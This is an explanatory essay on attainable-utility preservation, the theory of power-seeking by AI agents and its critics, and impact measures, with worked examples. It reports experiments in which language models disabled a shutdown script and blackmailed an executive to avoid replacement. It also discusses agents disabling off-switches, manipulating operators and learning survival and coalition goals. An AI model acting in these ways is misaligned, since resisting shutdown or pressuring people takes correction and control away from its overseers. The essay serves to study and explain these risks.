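# Attainable-utility preservation and power-seeking in the design of aligned AI systems

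## What are attainable utility and power?

Attainable-utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an artificial agent from causing damage or gaining control that its designers did not ask for. The agent earns reward for its task and receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the method and a mathematical theory of why an agent might seek power. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. Money gives power in this sense, and so does the freedom to carry on without interference.

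*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) traces the worry about power-seeking AI to Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Before the idea was put into mathematics, they suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals, and might gain power over people. Sceptics replied that people with this fear were projecting human ambition onto machines.

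Whether power in an AI's hands is bad depends on what the AI does with it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned when it is trying to do what its users want. This definition doesn't cover skill, so an aligned assistant can still book the wrong flight. An unaligned AI pursues goals that its users do not share, and making it more intelligent does not fix this. Turner borrows an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine built to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers because that raises its chance of success. Such a machine may correctly predict that people would object, but its objective gives their objection no weight.

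### A robot, a vase and an off-switch

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, divide every such problem into the same parts. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

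A robot is in a small room with a vase one step ahead of it, a doorway one step beyond the vase, and an off-switch on the wall beside the robot. If the robot walks straight ahead, it smashes the vase and reaches the doorway in two steps. Walking around the vase takes four. The designer wants the robot in the doorway, so she gives it a reward of 1 for every step that ends there and 0 for every other step.

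How good is each route? Adding up rewards without end would give infinity for both, so the usual practice is to discount. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 shrinks each later reward by one more factor of γ, and the total, or return, is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that a reward of 1 at every step forever has the finite value 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The straight route gives no reward at the first step and 1 at every step after that, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The detour gives 1 at every step from the fourth onwards, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

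Two functions generalise this sum. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve starting from state s. The action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. V\* is therefore the Q\* of the best available action. For the robot and its doorway, V\* at the start is 9, and the action with that value is stepping straight into the vase.

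The agent smashes the vase because the designer forgot to penalise doing so, not out of malice. A one-off penalty of 2 would have been enough to prevent it, since 9 − 2 = 7 is less than 7.29. But a real room contains many things that a designer can forget. Turner gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards specifically.

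### Attainable utility

Attainable utility is another name for optimal value, the most that an agent can expect to achieve for a given goal from its current state. The new name is useful when we compute this quantity for goals that nobody has set. For example, if a robot's task is to reach the doorway, we can still compute how well it could do if its task were to keep the vase whole, to have the vase in pieces, or to be off.

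The table gives Q-values for four goals, again with γ = 0.9. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends as described. Each Q-value assumes that the robot takes the action at the head of the column and then acts optimally for the goal in that row. In the two left columns, nobody is near the switch. In the two right columns, an operator is about to press it, and the robot will be off by the end of the step unless it disables the switch now. Disabling the switch is irreversible. The first three goals give reward only while the robot is running.

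| Reward of 1 for every step that ends with… | Wait | Smash the vase | Let the operator press | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot in the doorway | 8.1 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| the vase whole | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| the vase in pieces | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| the robot off | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 9.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

Compared with waiting, smashing the vase reduces the attainable utility of having a whole vase from 10 to 0, while the goals that benefit gain about 1 each. The loss is larger than each gain because smashing the vase is irreversible. A robot that waits can still smash the vase a moment later, losing one step's reward, but a robot that has smashed it can never have it whole again. Turner makes the same point about a factory, where spilt paint sets back every objective that involves a clean floor, and damage to expensive equipment sets back every objective for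 which the equipment is useful.

Disabling the off-switch, by contrast, raises three of the four attainable utilities from zero to nearly their full amount. The three goals have nothing in common, and two of them contradict each other, but the robot must be running whether it is to guard the vase or destroy it. The loss from shutdown also grows as the discount rate approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 is worth 100 instead of 10, and shutdown forfeits all of it.

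### Power in words

Averaging an agent's attainable utilities over a range of goals gives a measure of its power, shown in the bottom row of the table. By this measure, the robot loses power when it smashes the vase, loses far more when the operator switches it off, and keeps much of its power by disabling the switch. Two of the averages are 6.8 only by coincidence. Turner and colleagues refine the average into a formula they call POWER, which leaves out the reward for the state the agent already occupies and rescales the rest.

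The definition draws on a philosophical view that Turner and colleagues call dispositional, which holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder for them to achieve. Ordinary language also links power with ability. Turner remarked on AXRP that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

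The definition also unifies several goals that earlier writers had listed separately. They had proposed that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as survival, resources, information and better thinking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that many if not all of these count as power-seeking. An agent must survive to have any power, and resources, information and better thinking each increase what it can do.

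Two choices in the table are somewhat questionable, though. The first is the rule that the first three goals bring no reward once the robot is off. A vase can stay whole after the robot is turned off, and if the reward for a whole vase also continued, that goal would give the robot no reason to touch the switch. The second is the choice of goals. Adding two more that reward the robot for being off, making six in all, reverses the ranking, with letting the operator press the switch averaging 5 and disabling it averaging 4.5.

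A power score always depends on a set of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this about their own formula. For example, if the only goal under consideration is to be in the shutdown state, then the shutdown state has the greatest power. They therefore ask what holds for most ways of assigning goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is less optimistic, arguing that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantial information about its final goals. The ranking seems fairly secure for an off-switch, because being off removes so many options at once. It is much less secure between, say, a robot with more money and a robot with more information.

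### Whose ability?

Every number so far measures what the *robot* can achieve. But when a robot smashes a vase, it is the owner who minds, because they can no longer put it on the table. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Turner and asked why the mathematics measures the robot's abilities at all.

Measuring the robot's ability rather than its owner's is largely a matter of convenience, since a designer knows exactly which actions a robot can take, but nobody has a good list of the actions open to a human. Turner also sees a link between the two abilities. If the owner can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do whatever the owner turns out to want, then the owner can achieve at least as much as the robot can by telling the robot to do it. The link is loose (Turner's example is that a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than its owner), and it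 doesn't hold at all when the owner cannot correct the robot.

The off-switch is an obvious case where the robot's attainable utility and the operator's diverge. Disabling it raises the robot's attainable utility for almost every goal but lowers the operator's for an important one, stopping the robot.

### Correction, and two ways for a goal to go wrong

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Turner warned on AXRP that the word means different things to different people, and he distinguished two meanings. The first, off-switch corrigibility, is whether people can physically turn off the agent and any subagents, which are further agents it has built or set in motion. The second, freedom from manipulation, is harder to check, because an agent might leave its off-switch working but talk its operator out of wanting to use it.

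Corrigibility matters so much here because Turner treats reward design as a game played in rounds, in which designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers notice what went wrong and supply a better one. If the agent has smashed the vase, the better reward comes too late to protect it, but if the agent has disabled the switch, the designers may have no way to make it adopt the new reward.

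Turner requires that a corrigible agent have an incentive to accept shutdown but no incentive to bring it about. Rewarding the robot for being off, the bottom goal in the table, doesn't meet this requirement, because the robot then walks nowhere, presses its own switch and never does any work.

The problem so far has been a reward that the designer got wrong. Researchers call the problem of getting the reward right outer alignment. The robot that smashes the vase has an outer alignment problem, because it does what its reward favours and the reward omits something the designer cares about. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained for. Suppose the designer fixes the reward by adding a penalty for breaking the vase, then trains the robot in rooms where a green mat always lies in the doorway. The robot could score perfectly and still have learned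 to head for green mats, and nobody would find out until it entered a room with the mat somewhere else.

Turner's dissertation sketches a more alarming version, in which agents are trained on a broad range of tasks in settings they share with other agents. In this scenario, the agents learn objectives that prioritize staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because doing these things raised their scores during training. The reward function contains no such objectives, so a designer could read all of it without seeing a problem.

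In a Markov decision process, the agent's goal is by definition its reward function, and a theorem about V\* and Q\* describes an agent that maximises it. A trained neural network need not be such an agent, which limits what the mathematics can establish. A penalty written into the reward is therefore primarily a tool for outer alignment. Turner said on AXRP that restricting impact "doesn't engage with issues like inner alignment", and that inner alignment seemed the more pressing problem.

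### Two answers

Because power helps with nearly any goal, a designer might try to restrain the AI's power. AUP does this by subtracting from the task reward a penalty for changes in attainable utility. Ideally, the penalty is large enough that the robot walks around the vase and leaves the switch alone. Designers don't need to specify what people value, because the robot can detect a sharp rise or fall in its own abilities without any concept of the vase's worth or its operator's authority.

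A rival approach lets the AI gain power and focuses on who ends up holding it. Jessica Taylor, in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, proposes estimating what kinds of power an unaligned "benchmark" AI would try to acquire, then designing an aligned AI to acquire the same kinds for its user. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), named the argument's premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The premise is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and capture a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources and control that they can decide how to use later. Such an AI would score badly on any penalty for gaining power. Its safety depends instead on its being aligned and on its users keeping control of what it acquires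 for them.

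## Why would an AI with almost any goal seek power?

Both approaches rest on the premise that power helps with nearly any goal. Turner and colleagues proved a precise version of this premise by counting the reward functions for which an agent does best to keep its options open. Their critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute how much we can infer from such a count about an AI that somebody has designed and trained.

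### The POWER formula

The averages in the robot's table covered only four goals. Turner and colleagues use a probability distribution over reward functions instead, and define the power of a state s at discount rate γ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over reward functions drawn from that distribution. V\*(s) includes the reward R(s) for already being in state s, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts POWER on the same scale as reward per step. For example, if the agent moves in one step to a state worth r per step and never leaves, then V\*(s) − R(s) is γr + γ²r + ⋯ = γr/(1−γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r.

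Now suppose the robot must choose between n permanent end states, and their rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The robot will pick the best one, so its POWER is the average of the largest of n random numbers. All n numbers fall below x with probability xⁿ, which gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}=\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The robot's POWER is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, so each further option adds less than the one before. An option that the agent can use only part of the time also adds less than one it can always use. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state and back, but cannot stay at the neighbour. At γ = 0.9 its POWER is about 0.59, compared with 0.67 if it could stay in either state.

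Suppose the robot has four possible end states, one of which is being off for good. It will choose to be off only if that state has the highest of the four rewards, which is true for a quarter of reward functions. Under the other three quarters, it will avoid shutdown. If there are 99 alternatives to being off, it will avoid shutdown under 99% of reward functions.

The robot's POWER with three end states is 3/4, and so is the share of goals that avoid shutdown when there are three alternatives. But POWER is an average reward, while the share is a fraction of reward functions. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead, POWER would be 7.5, and the share would still be 3/4.

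### Rearranging the rewards

Designers do not choose an AI's rewards at random, so Turner and colleagues prove their main results without assuming that rewards are independent or uniform. They compare any given reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. The full set of rearrangements is called the function's orbit.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes. The player can die to a ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members, one for each way of assigning the rewards to the outcomes.

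| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six rows favour dying to the ghost, and four favour survival. Each row that favours dying has two partners below it, one made by swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

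The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and can't get to either side in any other way.

1. Suppose also that everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every left-hand future into a right-hand one. Turner and colleagues then say that the right contains a copy of the left.
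2. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better, and swap the rewards within each pair of states. The best left-hand future now has a twin on the right with exactly the rewards it used to have, and going right is strictly better.
3. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Every reward function that favours the left has a partner of its own that favours the right.
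4. Within each orbit, then, at least as many reward functions favour the right as favour the left. Counting ties, going right is at least as good as going left for at least half of the orbit.

"At least half" is a modest conclusion, and it requires an exact copy, which few environments contain. Turner and colleagues reach a stronger result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. For these agents, we only need to compare the places, or loops of places, where the agent could end up. Being off is one such place, and the agent cannot leave it. If at least two other resting places are available, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. Pac-Man has thousands of resting places. Turner and colleagues did not extend this result about optimal choices to discount rates just below 1, leaving that to future work.

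The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour on the way to the states where those functions give high reward. Similarly, a person who only wants to reach the next village would have more options if they travelled through the capital, but they would arrive later.

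### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument doesn't need AI systems to be optimal, which real ones rarely are at anything complicated. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from dying to surviving if some way of rearranging settings turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then in each orbit (a set of settings that can be rearranged into one another), at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

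In the Pac-Man example, a perfect planner is retargetable, and so is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. A rule that always chooses death is not, because changing its setting makes no difference. But a rule that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random also qualifies, and it survives two times in three only because there are two kinds of fruit. Retargetability alone therefore does not show that an agent is dangerous, or even competent.

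Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, to show why competence matters. Suppose a learning algorithm can master the first few rooms, and its reward depends on the items the player is carrying at the end. If a key is worth more than a sword, the trained player can stay in the first room, where there is a key. If the sword is worth more, the player leaves to find it. An older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable in general, because a method is good largely to the extent that it can train an agent for many different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow as training methods became more useful.

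Still, a designer doesn't pick a setting at random, and training is supposed to rule out bad goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals remain possible after training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour was optimal in every state it visited during training. They then consider a new state where the agent can shut down or carry on.

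Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal in the set. Suppose that shutting down is optimal for some goal, and that shutdown gives its reward only once. A state the agent can keep returning to gives its reward repeatedly, so shutdown can be optimal only if its single reward is larger. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent does better by staying on and collecting the larger one repeatedly. If there are n such states, each goal for which shutdown is better has n counterparts for which staying on is better. Staying on is therefore better for at least n/(n+1) of the goals that rank one option above the other.

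Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that the discount rate is high, that rewards can't be negative, and that no state from training can be reached from the new state. Perhaps their most demanding assumption is that training picks the agent's goal at random from the goals compatible with training. The robot that learned to head for green mats also had such a goal, but in a new building it would go wrong by looking for mats rather than by valuing the rooms in random order. It might well avoid shutdown too, since a robot that is off reaches no mats, but we would predict that from its actual goal rather than by counting the goals it could have had.

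Turner himself has a reservation about applying these results to trained networks. He and Tadepalli note that they use "reward function" loosely when they describe a trained agent's goals. Turner had argued elsewhere that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to maximise reward. Reward determines how training changes the network, which is not the same as giving it a goal. The theorems are therefore hard to read as forecasts of what a designer's reward function will produce.

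### How much can a count of goals predict?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems offer little support for the fear that AI will disempower humanity. Power may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

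Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, is also unproved.

Thorstad's sharpest objection is to the counting itself. Someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we rearrange a decent person's values in every possible way, three quarters of the results will favour something other than helping. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot with three alternatives to being off. But we can't infer from this what a decent person will do, because decent people don't get their values from such rearrangements.

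The count might instead describe our ignorance. We don't know what goals a future AI will have, so perhaps we should treat the rearrangements as equally likely. Thorstad replies that this assumes designers have almost no influence over the result. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that it is hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly supports this suspicion, since it takes into account everything that training establishes in familiar situations. But it has the same problem, because it still counts rearrangements of whatever training leaves open.

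Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a practical version of the same objection. Evolution often favoured power-seeking in humans, whereas AI developers can train against it, perhaps without much difficulty. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but he notes that the worry rests on power being useful for achieving objectives, not on AIs resembling humans. He therefore expects a system that plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective to have a reason to seek power by default. This version of the argument doesn't rely on counting goals, but it does assume that the objective is bad.

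Thorstad also offers a puzzle called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. The counting argument now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If there are three end states outside Dreamland and 97 states inside it, the robot in the earlier example goes to Dreamland under 97% of reward functions. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent will see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the argument about the off-switch. Or the defender could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case it offers an easy solution to the problem of AIs that won't shut down.

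The first answer is surely right. The number of states depends on how finely someone chose to describe the world, and goals depend on some differences between states but not others. This seriously weakens the counting argument. It does less to weaken the claim that survival is useful, because that claim can be supported without counting states. An agent that stays on can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had been off, simply by doing nothing, and it has other options as well.

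Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that the theorems are supposed to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which can't capture how a sophisticated mind weighs reasons. This objection seems weaker. Turner and colleagues prove results about what an optimal policy does, however the agent works it out, and a reward function can give any amount of weight to human welfare. The problem is that the theorems treat that reward function as just one arrangement among many.

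### Random desires and real choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts an assumption that Thorstad disputes, that we don't know what goals an AI would have, but still finds little reason to expect catastrophe. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires about how the world turns out are chosen at random. If Sia faces a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station. With three or more acts, she is slightly more likely to prefer those with more certain results. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

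Much of the difference between this result and the finding that three quarters of goals avoid shutdown comes from the choices Sia can make later. Suppose she can switch herself off now, or stay on and then pick whichever of three futures she likes best. She is comparing one random value with the best of three, so she prefers to stay on under three quarters of goals. Gallow accepts this, and concludes that Sia will be biased towards choices that leave her more choices later.

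But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival or power as we normally understand them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. Sia also prefers plans with more certain results. When a forum reader pressed him on this, Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are more numerous but have less predictable results, so the two biases work against each other, and he had no idea which would be stronger.

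A deeper disagreement is over whether goals concern only results or also how they are reached. Gallow lets Sia care about both. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer not to interrupt her calculations to take over the world's computers. When each act has its own set of possible consequences, with separate random values, an act that brings more resources need not be more attractive. If Sia cares only about how many digits she ends up with, the computers are plainly worth having. Real goals presumably fall in between, and a developer who trains an AI to dislike certain methods is trying to make it care more about how it reaches its results.

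In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney allows different routes to lead to the same outcomes, and so finds more support for the idea that power attracts agents with almost any goal. He defines an agent's power by its available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one extra. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, provided it chooses either with equal probability when the two are equally good. If the more powerful position also leaves room to improve on each of the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. More money or computing power might provide that room, at least approximately.

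Gallow warned that defining power as ability that involves no trade-offs makes its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent will take risks to gain power, and that they cover survival and free information as special cases. But he admits that a real choice between two options almost always involves trade-offs, with neither option including everything the other offers. His doubts about ranking such options rest on a proof that no complete ranking of positions by power could correctly predict, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

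Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on how many outcomes would satisfy it. In a case with four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent satisfied by any of three outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

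This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive whether many outcomes would satisfy the agent or only a few. Suppose that seizing power would give an agent a 99% chance of achieving its goal, and that a failed attempt would leave it with no chance. If its chance without seizing power is 10%, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the risk of failure is below about 90%. If its chance is already 90%, the risk must be below about 9%. An AI that can get most of what it wants peacefully therefore has much less reason to gamble. Tarsney accordingly expects the argument to have little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can hope for complete control.

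Tarsney also considers agents with a built-in dislike of seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, such a dislike is no more likely than a built-in liking, so the general tendency to seek power remains. But developers are not in that position, since they can try to train the dislike in. He leaves open the empirical question of whether they will succeed.

Other philosophers challenge narrower parts of the argument. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal don't support the argument's conclusions about danger. Gallow found that random desires do favour keeping one's desires unchanged, at least in many simple decisions. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right,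 an AI could let people change its goals without reasoning badly, though it wouldn't necessarily do so.

### Language models and the off-switch

Experiments can show whether current systems behave as the theorems lead us to expect. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave thirteen language models simple maths problems and access to a computer's command line. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could read and edit the shutdown script. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes disabled it to finish the problems. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the rate of interference reached 97% in the worst case.

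This looks like the off-switch in the robot's room, but the models had been told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reran an early version of the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, adding a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and the models stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions helped, though not with every model. The two explanations overlap, because the theorems require only a goal that shutdown would interrupt, not a fear of death, and an overriding urge to finish maths problems is such a goal.

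In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen models in a fictional company with access to its email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

These figures do not estimate how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. The scenario leaves the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and the model may be imitating thrillers in its training data. In a variant with instructions to consider whether the scenario was a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. An agent that resists replacement only for the sake of its goal should stop resisting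 when its successor will pursue the same goal. Lynch and colleagues tested this, and some models still resorted to blackmail, which fits imitation or a learned attachment to survival better than it fits the mechanism in the theorems.

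## How does attainable utility preservation work?

AUP was first meant to prevent unintended damage, such as a robot smashing a vase because its designer forgot to penalise breaking things, rather than more serious problems like blackmail or disabled off-switches. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called this kind of damage a negative side effect and suggested penalising change to the environment in general, so that designers don't have to list every possible disruption in advance. This requires a measure of how much an action changes the environment, and the obvious measures all encourage bad behaviour of their own.

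### Earlier impact measures

The simplest impact measure is the distance between the world's present state and its state when the robot started. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalized for this distance would resist all change, including natural processes and people's actions. The distance also depends on how someone describes the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only whether the fan is on.

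They also considered penalising empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. And an agent trying to keep its empowerment low might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) compares how the world would be with the AI switched on and how it would be without it. It describes each world using billions of variables, in the hope that an AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing most of them. This comparison separates the AI's effects from everyone else's, but someone still has to choose the variables.

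Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measured lost options by looking at all the states that the agent could still reach. A flat ban on irreversible actions is too strict because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A fixed penalty for making the original state unreachable doesn't discourage further damage, because an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

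The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if the agent can never get there. If s is the agent's current state and s′ is the baseline, the relative reachability penalty is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

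where the sum runs over every state x in the set of states 𝒮. In words, it is the average loss of reachability.

Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing else matters. There are eight possible states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. After breaking one vase it can reach four, after two it can reach two, and after three it can reach only one. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalties are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, whereas a penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be 1 in all three cases. Relative reachability grows with the damage, but the third vase adds only a quarter as much as the first. Few owners would value their vases this way. The penalties give every state the same weight, and most goals are not about reaching one exact state.

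### Turner's 2018 proposal

Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines impact in terms of goals instead of states. It starts with bad impact, which is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and generalizes this to define impact as any *change* in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because the agent can still do almost everything it could before. Turning the planet into paperclips has a huge impact because it uses up resources needed for every other goal. Gaining a widely useful ability also has a large impact because it makes many goals easier to achieve.

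AUP measures the agent's abilities rather than humanity's, which the post argues is simpler and leads to better behaviour. The drawback, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, is that AUP protects the agent's own options. Harm to other people counts only if it also changes what the agent could do.

In its original form, AUP covers every goal that a computer program could score from 0 to 1, and a deactivated agent scores 0 on all of them. To limit impact, the designer builds a device that makes a single paperclip, uses the impact of operating it as the unit, and gives the agent a budget of N units. An action's scaled penalty is its impact divided by N units. Since no goal can score above 1, the agent never chooses an action with a scaled penalty above 1.

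The post applies this to an off-switch. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a human is about to shut it down, and the penalty covers three goals, each of which scores 1 if the agent reaches a particular square. If the agent does nothing, its attainable utility for each goal is 0.05. Disabling the switch raises all three to 1, an average change of 0.95. With a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which exceeds the budget of one unit, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Shutting itself down would reduce each attainable utility from 0.05 to 0, a scaled penalty of 0.1.

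The post also proves that any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it can achieve some other goal too. Such an action is therefore always penalized, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the penalty is large. The theorem is also weaker than it sounds because the goals can concern actions as well as results, so there is always a goal that scores 1 for histories beginning with the action and 0 for histories beginning with inaction.

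### The AUP formula

No practical agent can consider every computable goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the proposal into something that an ordinary reinforcement learner can compute. The designer supplies a task reward R and a finite list of auxiliary goals, each with its own Q-values. One of the agent's actions, written ∅, is doing nothing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

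$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The scale is usually the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing:

$$\mathrm{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

For each state and action, the agent's training reward is then

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}=R-\lambda\times\frac{\mathrm{Penalty}}{\mathrm{Scale}}$$

where λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and three choices. It can do nothing, take a detour, or take a shortcut that breaks something.

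| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary Q-values | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 10, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 2, 6, 8 | 12 | 0.6 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. The shortcut reduces the first value by 8 and raises the third by 4, so its penalty is 12. The detour is better than the shortcut when

$$0.9-0.05\lambda>1-0.6\lambda$$

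which means when λ is above about 0.18. At λ = 0.67, the detour is worth about 0.87 and the shortcut about 0.60.

The absolute value signs in the penalty stop gains from cancelling losses. Without them, the shortcut's net change would be only 4 out of 20, and the robot wouldn't take the detour unless λ exceeded 0.67.

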